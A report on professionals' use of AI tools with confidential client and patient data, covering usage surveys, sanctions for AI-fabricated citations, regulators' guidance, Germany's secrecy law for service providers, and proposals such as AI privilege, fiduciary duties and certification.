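The best figure on AI use by American lawyers probably comes from the State Bar of Texas, because it is a professional body with no software to sell. In its *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 62% of attorneys reported using AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Legal publishers report even more use. The figure is 83% in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), and according to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of attorneys at law firms use AI at least once a week.

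Of the Texas attorneys who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, or about 39% of all survey respondents. Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers, has less than half as many users. These figures don't measure how many attorneys have revealed client information. Some have business accounts, and the most common use is legal research, for which a lawyer can often ask about a rule without mentioning the client. Attorneys who avoid AI most often cited ethical concerns as the reason.

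The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports a similar level of use in medicine. In the survey behind it, the most common use was summarizing medical research (39%), which needs no patient data. However, the AMA's *Physician AI sentiment report* shows that 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to summarize charts. It is hard to do either without giving the tool patient information, which is fine if the hospital has the right contract. The average respondent had 2.3 uses for AI, up from 1.1 in 2023, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA*.

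The figures on unapproved tools come from companies that sell approved ones. Today's Family Lawyer's *Survey reveals widespread use of unauthorised and open source AI* reports that 59% of legal professionals surveyed for Access Legal, a British software company, had used unapproved AI for client work. The article treats this as a direct breach of solicitors' conduct rules, but a solicitor could use the free version of ChatGPT for client work without revealing anything about the client, for example by asking it to explain a tax rule.

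Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* describes a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI tools to hospitals. The 57% includes people who had come across such a tool but not used it. Of the doctors surveyed, 15% said they had used one, and one in ten of all respondents had used one for direct patient care. The true figures may be higher, since people don't like to admit breaking their employer's rules.

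Some professionals are probably tired of waiting for their employers to evaluate AI tools. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* quotes one physician whose hospital had been "evaluating AI tools" for two years, and another who was using ChatGPT "on my own" in the meantime. Nearly half of the physicians surveyed rated their organization's communication about AI as poor.

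Many law firms have no AI policy. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) covers a survey by the software company 8am, in which nearly seven in ten legal professionals used generative AI for work. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reports 8am's findings that 43% of firms had no AI policy and no plan for one, 54% offered no training, and only 9% had a policy and enforced it. Training seems to be becoming more common, since Law360 found that the share of attorneys without any had fallen from 45% to 34%.

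A policy isn't enough if nobody hears about it. Avant's *Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI* describes an Australian trainee doctor whose practice had not told its doctors directly about its AI policy. The practice now allows specific scribes and explains the policy to doctors when they join. In England, the second solicitor in the *Munir* decision said staff at his firm had no means of using AI. Legal Futures reports that the tribunal replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI.

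| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered, and when | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Bar of Texas | The bar itself | Texas attorneys, 2026 | Use of AI |
| Bloomberg Law | A legal publisher | Over 700 lawyers, reported June 2026 | Use of AI at work |
| Law360 | A legal publisher | Attorneys at firms and in-house, 2026 | How often they use AI at work |
| 8am, in LawNext | A legal software company | Over 1,300 legal professionals, September and October 2025 | Use of generative AI for work; firms' policies |
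| Access Legal, in Today's Family Lawyer | A legal software company | 200 UK legal professionals, reported 2026 | Use of "unapproved AI applications" for client work |
| AMA | A professional association | Nearly 1,700 physicians, January and February 2026 | Professional use of AI, by task |
| Wolters Kluwer, in Fierce Healthcare | A seller of health care AI | 518 health care staff, December 2025 | Using or encountering unauthorized tools |

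None of these figures shows how many people put a client's letter or a patient's chart into a consumer account. The evidence is weaker still for translators, because the Danish and Spanish surveys described earlier counted how many used AI but not how many had the client's permission. A better survey would ask professionals what they last pasted into an AI tool, whose account they used and whether the client knew. It would also have to be anonymous, because an honest answer could be an admission of misconduct.

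### The solicitor who admitted using ChatGPT

Tahir Mohammed's use of ChatGPT came out because he had cited a case that doesn't exist. When the Upper Tribunal asked for an explanation, he denied "unequivocally" that AI had drafted his grounds of appeal, but said his firm occasionally used it for administrative jobs such as summarizing decision letters. He later conceded that he could not rule out AI as the source of the false case. At the hearing in October 2025, the judges asked him more about ChatGPT, and he told them about the emails to clients.

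Mohammed promised to tell the clients and both of his regulators, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and the Immigration Advice Authority. The tribunal made no referral because he had reported himself the day before the hearing. That report was about the false case, so the tribunal was relying on him to report the ChatGPT use as well. Legal Futures' *SRA warns profession over AI misuse amidst investigations* wrongly states that the tribunal referred a solicitor for putting client documents into ChatGPT. Neither regulator appears to have published a decision about Mohammed. His firm responded by forbidding staff to use any AI tool for any work.

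The tribunal was inconsistent about the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The judges advised lawyers who have done this to consult the regulator, but in the summary at the top of the decision they wrote that such conduct should "in any event" be referred to it. The difference is important for a solicitor deciding whether to report a colleague.

The SRA has since made its own position clearer. In the SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published on August 17, it reports instances of solicitors entering confidential client information into public AI tools. Solicitors are to satisfy themselves that client data:

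- stays in a secure environment;
- is out of reach of unauthorized third parties;
- doesn't train AI models, unless someone has explicitly authorized this and it is appropriate;
- is not kept longer than necessary.

The SRA warns that paid tools may fall short too, and that anyone who disregards the notice risks disciplinary action.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has had few reports to act on so far. According to the Law Gazette, it received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and is investigating issues that include confidentiality, citations and supervision. The SRA regulates more than 180,000 solicitors, so that is about one report for every 4,300. If only 1% of solicitors had put one client document into a consumer AI account that year, there would have been 1,800 cases.

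### Action by data protection authorities

Data protection authorities usually act against the organization. In the Victorian child protection case, the commissioner addressed the order to the department, not the worker who had used ChatGPT. The Dutch authority received its reports as breach notifications from employers. Alston & Bird note that one came from a telecom company where an employee had entered a file of customers' addresses, and that the authority responded with general guidance.

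Data protection authorities can punish individuals, however. In June 2026, Lithuania's State Data Protection Inspectorate fined a physician €1,153 for breaking data protection rules. Its *Fine imposed on doctor for personal data protection violations* (2026) doesn't mention AI, so the case shows only that a European regulator can fine a doctor personally over patients' data. The case began in December 2024, when a health center reported a breach, and took about 18 months.

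### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts have dealt with false citations far more often. Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble, sanctions and State Bar discipline loom* gives figures from a database kept by Damien Charotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. By mid-January 2026, the database held 806 cases worldwide in which AI had produced false material, 312 of them involving lawyers. Most of the rest involved people representing themselves. At least 186 cases had led to monetary sanctions, and courts had referred 70 to regulators.

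In April 2026, the State Bar of California publicized three disciplinary matters, all involving fabricated legal authorities, according to Mohebbi and Brewer. Only one, against Sepideh Ardestani, had reached a result. She admitted filing a motion in a wage case that cited nonexistent decisions and misquoted or misused others. She had called the errors "typographical" and denied that AI caused them. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that a federal judge had already sanctioned her $1,500. The State Bar Court then imposed a year's probation, another $1,000 and a one-year suspension, of which she had to serve 30 days. It counted her lack of candor against her but gave her credit for 14 years without discipline.

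The bar had charged two other lawyers, one over a personal injury case and the other over a trademark suit. Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* (2026) attributes the errors in all three matters to AI, although Ardestani disputed this. The charges Law360 lists against the other two concern competence, diligence, honesty and following court rules. None concerns confidentiality, though a lawyer who has a chatbot draft a motion will probably tell it something about the case.

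Other regulators have been harsher. The Law Gazette reports that a Toronto sole practitioner was suspended for six months after presenting fake authorities from ChatGPT and repeatedly denying responsibility. In England, a disciplinary tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used AI-generated quotes and citations while defending himself before it (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). In several of these cases, the lawyer made things worse by not being frank about the error.

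### Why regulators rarely see a prompt

A judge can check a citation in a minute. When the Upper Tribunal looked up the reference Mohammed gave, it found a case about equal pay for female support staff. Opposing lawyers have good reason to check citations too, and a judge who finds a false one can penalize the lawyer or contact the regulator directly.

Normally, only the user and the provider can see a prompt. If a lawyer pastes a client's bank statements into a chatbot before writing a letter, the client sees only the finished letter and may be satisfied with it. Nothing in a well-written letter shows what the lawyer did. The provider may still have the text, but it has no obvious way of knowing whether the client agreed.

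Confidentiality breaches are also harder to prove than fabricated citations. Citing a nonexistent case is wrong whichever tool produced it, but whether a prompt breaches a duty depends on the account, the contract, the settings and what the client had agreed to. A regulator would need to establish all of these, perhaps months after the lawyer had deleted the chat.

Prompts therefore tend to come to light through an employer's network logs, an admission or a lawsuit over something else. In *Shealy* and *Airbnb v. Tillman*, opponents learned about the AI use because they were already disputing documents. California's new disclosure rule may expose more cases from January 2027, because a judge or opponent can ask how the lawyer used AI. Until such checks are more common, the lack of sanctions is very weak evidence that professionals follow the rules.

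### Who can act against whom

| | Lawyers | Physicians | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | Can suspend or remove the right to practice | Can restrict or remove the license | In many countries there isn't one |
| Voluntary association | Can expel a member, who may still practice | The same | Can discipline or expel members, who may still work |
| Data protection authority | In Europe, can fine a firm or sole practitioner | The same; in the US, HHS enforces HIPAA, mainly against organizations | In Europe, can fine a freelancer |
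| Civil court | Client can sue for negligence or breach of confidence | Patient can sue under state or national law, but not under HIPAA itself | Agency or client can sue for breach of contract |
| Employer or agency | Can dismiss the lawyer | Can dismiss the physician | Can stop sending work |

For a freelance translator who belongs to no association, the agency is the most likely to enforce confidentiality rules. It can stop working with the translator without proving a breach, but it might prefer not to tell its own client what happened.

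Clients also have to complain to the right body. The SRA redirects complaints about poor service to the Legal Ombudsman, so it may redirect a client who writes only that the solicitor "used AI badly". A complaint that the solicitor disclosed confidential documents without permission is clearly about misconduct, which is a matter for the SRA.

### What clients can find out and claim

The Law Gazette reports that in a survey of 500 members of the public in the UK and Ireland, only 7% of clients recalled a lawyer telling them that AI was involved in their matter. Some of the others may have had lawyers who didn't use AI, or may have forgotten a disclosure in their engagement letter.

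In Europe, people can ask an organization what personal data it holds about them and who has received it. But the organization can only disclose what it knows about, and it may not know what its staff typed into their own accounts. In the United States, a medical practice should tell patients if it discovers a reportable breach, but a physician who doesn't think that entering patient information into an AI tool was a breach won't report it. Asking the AI company is unlikely to help, because it organizes its records by account holder, not by the people mentioned in the chats.

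A client who does find out may still have little to claim. In a negligence suit, the client normally has to prove a loss, and a letter that sat on a provider's server for 30 days probably caused none. European law also allows compensation for distress, but the client has to show it. California patients, however, can claim under the state's medical confidentiality law without proving harm. Mohammed's clients may have sound complaints but be reluctant to start another dispute during an immigration case, particularly with their own adviser.

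A worried client could begin by asking the professional in writing which tool and account they used, what they entered and whether the chat still exists. If it does, the client should ask for a copy before asking the professional to delete it, because the chat is the client's best evidence.

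## Are professional duties adequate to govern how AI services handle data?

Professional duties are adequate for judging whether a lawyer, physician or translator should have sent a client's text to an AI company. They do much less to control what the company does with the text, because they usually bind only the professional. Some of these gaps need new law, but professional bodies could close others by issuing better guidance.

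### Why existing duties might be enough

The duty of confidentiality has lasted partly because it doesn't depend on any technology. The ABA's phrase "information relating to the representation" covers prompts as well as photocopies, and ethics committees applied the same duty to email and then to cloud storage. Courts adjusted too. According to Lawfare, a law firm can keep privileged documents on a cloud platform without waiving privilege if the platform helps it provide legal services and the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep the documents confidential. An AI service on similar terms seems to fit that rule fairly well.

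Detailed rules go out of date quickly. California's State Bar needed only one vote of its trustees to drop its 2023 instruction to anonymize client information, whereas a statute would have stayed in force until the legislature amended it. The new guidance applies to "any current or future" system of this kind, so it may last longer.

Existing duties also give the client one identifiable person to hold responsible. A client whose letter leaks may not know whether it leaked from the AI company, its cloud host or a contractor, but does know who received it first. That professional usually has a license or at least a reputation to lose, and knows the file well enough to keep a therapist's letter out of the material given to the AI tool. The AI company can't make that judgment because it doesn't know the client.

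California's ethics committee accepts this reasoning, but Mohebbi and Brewer acknowledge in their report to the trustees that further regulation may become necessary, including changes to the rules. The committee prefers to work through guidance and comments until AI raises problems that existing rules don't adequately address. This is a sensible default, but the committee doesn't explain what evidence would show that the rules had failed. Discipline cases are unlikely to provide it, because regulators so rarely see prompts. The legislature acted without waiting for it, and Governor Newsom signed SB 574 about four months after the trustees' vote, though the new statute also binds only the lawyer.

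### A duty that stops at the professional

A state bar can suspend a lawyer for sending a letter to the wrong company, but it has no power over the contractor at that company who reads it. Defenders of the existing rules can answer that professional duties never bound photocopy shops either, and that other laws often bind AI providers. HIPAA applies directly to an AI company that handles patient records for a hospital, and European regulators can fine a company that processes personal data on a client's behalf.

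This is a good answer for hospitals and a weaker one for American lawyers, whose files HIPAA mostly doesn't cover. It is also weak for business secrets in any country, since a merger plan may contain hardly any personal data. In those cases the provider may owe little beyond what it promised in its contract, and the client usually isn't a party to that contract.

Professionals also have to vouch for things they can't inspect, as Alan Tillman found when a protective order required him to certify that he could delete Airbnb's documents. The best reply is that confidentiality rules generally require reasonable care, not a guarantee. Lawyers can keep clients' money in banks without inspecting the vault because bank supervisors inspect the banks. But AI companies have no equivalent supervisor for client files, although data protection authorities can investigate how they handle personal data.

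The German bar has known about this problem for years. *Merkblatt zu Inhalt und Handhabung des neuen § 43e BRAO* (Rechtsanwaltskammer Düsseldorf, 2018), the Düsseldorf bar's leaflet on using outside services, concedes that lawyers may find it hard to tell whether a provider has suitable safeguards, or even what those would be. It refers them to the federal office for information security, but few sole practitioners are likely to consult a federal agency before buying a subscription.

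Part of this difficulty comes from vague guidance. *Addressing AI use in the Legal Profession*, an opinion piece from the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, points out that Ontario's conduct rules don't specify which checks on a vendor are enough. The rules also require lawyers to charge reasonable fees and work efficiently, so avoiding AI altogether may conflict with those duties. The piece calls on the Law Society of Ontario to set minimum standards for where providers store data, how long they keep it, how they encrypt it and what they promise by contract.

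That request seems reasonable, and the piece's own advice shows why lawyers need it. It advises them, in the meantime, to use AI only for work that doesn't disclose confidential information, such as summarizing documents. But a lawyer who uses a cloud tool to summarize a client's contract has to send the contract to that tool.

### What can change after the upload

If a lawyer checked ChatGPT's deletion terms on May 12, 2025, those terms were out of date the next day, when Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats. The lawyer had done nothing wrong and could not get the text back. Courts could always order a warehouse to keep a box of files, as defenders of the existing duties can point out, but a warehouse holds boxes for a limited number of firms, and a litigant would normally ask for particular ones.

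The federal Stored Communications Act limits civil subpoenas served on email and cloud storage providers, but Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) says consumer chatbots probably fall outside it. If the act did protect chats in the same way, the article argues, it would probably have prohibited the order that made OpenAI hand over millions of them. Congress could settle the question by naming AI conversations in the act, which no bar association or contract can do.

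Changes in a provider's terms are easier to deal with. The same lawyers note that prosecutors in *Heppner* quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without documents showing which terms governed the defendant's account, and that the judge ruled before the defense had filed a written response. A professional may therefore have to prove at short notice which contract applied on a particular day. Saving a dated copy of the terms is easy, and ethics committees could tell professionals to do it.

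### Small practices and translators

A large hospital can refuse a contract it doesn't like, but a sole practitioner has to accept the terms offered or find another product. Product names are little help in telling which terms apply. Bloomberg Government lists ChatGPT Pro, the Starter edition of Gemini Enterprise and Claude Team among products for professional use that may be on consumer terms, although Anthropic treats Claude Team as a business plan. If lawyers at a large New York firm have trouble telling consumer terms from business terms, a sole practitioner probably will too.

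Cost makes this harder. California's guidance treats subscriptions to general AI tools as overhead, which lawyers should cover through their fees rather than charge separately. A sole practitioner has fewer clients over whom to spread the cost of a safer account. But small practices don't need to negotiate for the most important term, because standard business accounts already come with a promise not to train on customers' text. They are less likely to get a right to audit the provider or a promise that its terms won't change.

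In many countries, translators also have no licensing body that can discipline them. Licensing them all would be expensive and might exclude competent people who translate from rare languages. A translator's license would also not bind an AI company, just as a lawyer's license does not. Confidentiality agreements and data protection law already cover many freelancers. A law that binds everyone who handles secrets entrusted to a professional would close part of the gap for clients who have neither protection.

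### Many letters in a few companies

Each lawyer who uses a chatbot weighs the risk to one client and may reasonably find it small. If 10,000 firms make the same judgment about the same provider, a single security failure could expose clients at every firm. No lawyer has a duty to consider this combined risk, or could reduce it much by leaving the provider.

In the copyright case against OpenAI, most of the chats that the court ordered the company to produce belonged to people with no connection to the lawsuit, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group. They were useful to the plaintiffs only because OpenAI held so many of them. European lawyers worry about dependence on providers as well as leaks. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) has warned that relying on a few dominant providers could threaten the legal profession's independence and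 even its self-government, according to the Hamburg bar (Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg).

Lawyers already keep their email with a few large companies, which probably protect it from burglars and hackers better than most firms could. That protection is less reassuring when it comes to court orders, because a large collection attracts litigants who would never subpoena 10,000 separate offices. Zero data retention reduces both risks because it leaves much less data to steal or subpoena, but individual firms have to ask for it.

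### Germany's secrecy law for service providers

Germany has gone furthest in extending the duty of professional secrecy to outside companies. Before 2017, a German lawyer who let an IT company see client files risked committing a crime, while the company's staff could repeat what they had read without breaking the criminal law on professional secrets. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung des Schutzes von Geheimnissen* (Bundesregierung, 2017), explains that it was impossible to get consent from everyone whose data might be in the files, and that even a contract binding the company to secrecy might not have protected the lawyer.

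The bill changed section 203 of the Criminal Code, under which professionals may share secrets with outside helpers, who can themselves be punished for revealing them. The rules also cover chains of subcontractors. A helper who brings in another helper must bind them to secrecy, and can be punished for failing to do so if the new helper reveals a secret.

A companion rule for lawyers, section 43e of their professional statute, adds requirements for choosing and contracting with a provider. The lawyer must choose the provider carefully. In the contract, the lawyer must warn the provider about the criminal penalties, limit it to learning what it needs for the job, and settle whether it may use subcontractors. According to Rechtsanwaltskammer Düsseldorf, an email exchange meets this rule's formal requirements, though data protection law may require more. If the provider no longer complies, the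 lawyer must stop using it immediately.

These requirements generally apply even if the client has consented to the service, unless the client expressly waives them too. In the United States, though possibly not in California from 2027, a client's consent can be enough to let a lawyer use a risky tool, but in Germany consent alone doesn't replace the contract. An ordinary consumer chatbot account is therefore probably unsuitable, since its standard terms are unlikely to contain a warning about German criminal law. A lawyer can check the terms for this warning in a few minutes, which is an advantage over a test of "reasonable" care.

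The scheme also covers some translators without licensing them. The Düsseldorf leaflet names translators among the outside helpers whom a lawyer may engage. The client must expressly agree before a translator works on documents specific to that client, even if the lawyer uses the same translator regularly. The translator can then face prosecution for revealing the client's secrets. The scheme does not cover a translator who works directly for a company, with no lawyer or physician involved.

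German law is also stricter than American ethics rules about what counts as disclosure. *Geheimnisschutzrechtliche Grenzen und datenschutzrechtliche Implikationen des Cloud Computing in der anwaltlichen Praxis* (Thielen, 2026) concludes that a lawyer discloses a secret by making it possible for the provider to read it, whether or not anyone does. Encryption can prevent this for simple storage, provided it also covers file and folder names, which often include the client's name. It can't prevent this for most cloud software, because the provider holds the keys and needs readable text. Methods for computing on encrypted text exist but are far from widespread use.

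Thielen considers consent a risky alternative to a contract under section 43e. According to BRAK (2025), the federal bar, clients are presumed under lawyers' professional rules to agree to a means of communication if they start using it and continue after a general warning about the risks. That works for email, but clients usually don't know which companies run a lawyer's cloud software, so Thielen thinks they rarely consent to it by implication. For express consent, the lawyer would have to explain the particular risks, which companies are involved and how much those companies could see.

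The German model has limits. Section 203 requires intent, so a provider that carelessly leaves a database open doesn't commit this crime. A German prosecutor would also have trouble reaching an engineer in California. For services abroad, the lawyer normally has to establish that secrets have protection comparable to Germany's. Rechtsanwaltskammer München, the Munich bar, points out that this matters especially for IT services. Lawyers can usually assume comparable protection within the EU, but for an American provider they again have to vouch for something they can't easily check.

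The statute hasn't ended the uncertainty about AI either. In April 2026, BWD, an association of German business law firms, asked parliament to clarify how section 43e applies to AI and to settle whether lawyers must tell clients that they use it (*Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung aufsichtsrechtlicher Verfahren*, 2026). These firms want to use AI more freely, so they have an interest in describing the present rules as a burden. But section 43e was written for services in general, and it isn't obvious how some of it applies to AI. For example, it limits what a provider may learn about a secret, and a company that trains a model on a letter could argue that nobody there has learned the secret.

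### Fiduciary duties for data companies

A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests first, as lawyers must for their clients. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that collect sensitive data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. An AI company with these duties could not use people's disclosures against them, even if its terms of service allowed it.

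Lina Khan and David Pozen, two other legal scholars, objected that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a business which profits from users' data would struggle to be loyal to both. A more basic difficulty for professional secrets is that the AI company's user is the lawyer, not the client whose letter the lawyer pasted in, so a provider could be perfectly loyal to the lawyer and owe the client nothing. A fiduciary law would also have to protect people mentioned in the text, and their interests may conflict, as a husband's and wife's do in a divorce file. The German approach seems more useful because it protects the secret regardless of who opened the account.

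### A privilege for AI conversations

In June 2025, Bloomberg Government notes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege". He compared using an AI to consulting a lawyer or a doctor, and thought the conversation deserved similar treatment. OpenAI was then fighting the order to preserve users' chats, so a privilege would have helped the company as well as its users, but that doesn't make Altman wrong. People ask chatbots about lawsuits and illnesses because professionals are expensive, and they may ask less candidly, or not at all, if an opponent can read the answers.

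In Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients In Court. It Shouldn't Be* (2026), a lawyer at a small firm makes the related argument that courts should recognize an expectation of privacy in clients' conversations with AI and base a privilege on it. The lawyer wants clients to use AI and relies on their work when taking on large energy companies, though many other lawyers complain about clients who arrive with bad contracts drafted by ChatGPT.

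Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, published in November 2025, argues that courts should refuse. Robbins, a law professor, finds four elements in the privileges that courts recognize:

- a trusting relationship between human beings;
- an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the person who hears the secret;
- a communication made for the protected purpose, such as getting legal advice;
- a public benefit large enough to justify losing the evidence.

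In his view, a conversation with a chatbot has none of these. A model can't lose a license, and a company can change its privacy promises. Courts would have to sort through billions of conversations on mixed subjects to decide which were about legal advice. He also expects people to pass damaging material through a chatbot to hide it, and AI companies to use the privilege to keep regulators from examining their systems.

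The first two elements are the most convincing. But Robbins's argument about duties partly supports imposing them on AI companies, since a legislature could create an enforceable duty of confidentiality. His worry about hiding evidence also seems exaggerated. Courts already refuse to protect an existing document merely because someone sent it to a lawyer, and they could apply the same rule to documents sent to a chatbot.

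Robbins prefers laws that limit what providers collect and how they use it, backed by independent audits and real penalties. He also suggests short default retention periods and training on sensitive conversations only with the user's permission. These measures would do more for a professional's client than a privilege would. But Robbins is too optimistic when he treats existing research practices as proof that companies can reliably de-identify chats, because models can often identify people from redacted text.

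In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, law professors Andrea Roth and Rebecca Wexler reject both positions and argue that existing privilege law can protect some conversations with chatbots. Courts have long extended the attorney-client privilege to outsiders whose help is necessary for the client to get legal services, and the client may choose the helper. In *Kovel*, the court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer finds and one the client brings along. In another case, a client discussed his Farsi notes with his lawyer while his son-in-law was there to interpret, and the notes stayed privileged.

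On this view, a client who uses a chatbot to organize facts for a lawyer might keep the privilege, but one who wants a second opinion out of curiosity probably wouldn't. The argument is especially strong for a client who needs a translation tool to write to the lawyer, because the tool takes the place of an interpreter.

Roth and Wexler also argue that a provider's use of prompts for training doesn't necessarily destroy privilege, since the client only has to take reasonable steps to keep a secret. They concede that Heppner might still have lost under their test. Some courts require the outsider's help to be nearly indispensable, which would be hard to show for a chatbot that only saved time.

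Their essay is somewhat reassuring for clients whose lawyers are careless. Only the client can waive the privilege, so it generally survives if the lawyer discloses something without authority. But the case they cite involved an email disclosed by mistake, and an opponent could argue that pasting a letter into a chatbot is different because it is deliberate.

None of this stops a provider from storing a client's letter, training on it or losing it to a hacker. Privilege doesn't block a valid warrant either. In June 2026, a New York court rejected a defendant's attempt to use privilege to stop a warrant for his ChatGPT conversations, although privilege can still limit what investigators may examine afterwards. An AI privilege would mainly help people who have no lawyer. For clients who have one, courts could protect most of what deserves protection by applying the test they already use for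 interpreters and accountants.

### Certified tools and group purchasing

Certification would directly address the problem of inspection. An independent examiner would check a product against a published standard, and professionals could rely on the result. The Rechtsanwaltskammer Düsseldorf already suggests certificates as one aid in choosing a provider, and Robbins wants ethics regulators to set minimum security standards for legal AI tools.

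A useful certificate would have to name the exact product and plan, and cover training, retention, staff access, backups, subcontractors and the provider's response to legal demands. AI companies change their products every few weeks, so the examiner would need to check again after important changes. Suppliers should not certify themselves, which is how NHS England's registry of ambient scribes works.

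Certification would be more useful to professionals if it came with some legal protection. A bar could announce that lawyers who use a certified tool within its limits have met their duty to investigate the provider. They would still have to choose which documents to upload, and a certificate wouldn't protect anyone who used the wrong account.

Group purchasing would help small practices most. American state bars have bought legal research subscriptions for their members for years. A bar with 50,000 members could ask an AI company for terms that a sole practitioner would never get, such as a right to audit, notice of legal demands and a contract fixed for two years. Germany's federal bar already runs a secure electronic mailbox for the country's lawyers. Translators' associations could also buy access, which would give freelancers a practical reason to join.

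However, group purchasing would put even more client files in one place, the danger the CCBE warned about. A bar that sells its members a tool may also be slow to discipline them for using it. Offering two or three providers and insisting on zero data retention would reduce the first problem. The second is harder to avoid unless a separate body buys the tools.

### Which problems need new law?

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would fix | What it would leave |
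|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy law for service providers | The provider's staff and subcontractors | The lack of a duty on those who hold the text | Inspection; foreign court orders |
| Fiduciary duties | AI companies | Disloyal use of an account holder's data | Clients, unless the law also protects people mentioned in the text |
| AI privilege | Courts and litigants | Use of chats as evidence | Storage, training, leaks and warrants |
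| Email-style protection for chats | AI companies and those who demand data from them | Mass disclosure in other people's lawsuits | Copies on the professional's own computer |
| Certification | Providers that apply for it | Inspection | Later changes; the wrong account |
| Group purchasing | The provider, by contract | Weak bargaining power | Concentration in a few companies |

Legislation is needed to impose a duty of confidentiality on AI providers, at least for secrets that HIPAA and data protection law don't cover. American legislatures could do this without copying Germany's criminal penalties, by making a company that accepts client files under a professional contract directly liable to the client for misusing them. The client could then sue without being a party to the contract. Legislation is also needed to limit litigants' access to the chats of people outside a lawsuit, because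 professionals can't prevent that access by contract.

Concentration probably needs to be regulated by law as well, but the right rule is less clear. A short legal limit on retention would leave less text to steal or subpoena, but it might prevent providers from detecting misuse spread over several weeks, which is Anthropic's reason for keeping some text for 30 days. Legislators would have to decide whether systems that leave the text in the customer's own storage work well enough to make a strict limit practical.

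Most of the other objections could be addressed without a statute, through better guidance or better purchasing decisions. Regulators could publish a list of acceptable contract terms, as Judge Dominguez Braswell did for one lawsuit in *Morgan*, and revise it every year. They could also tell professionals to keep a copy of the terms they relied on. Translators' associations could state whether members must ask before using AI.
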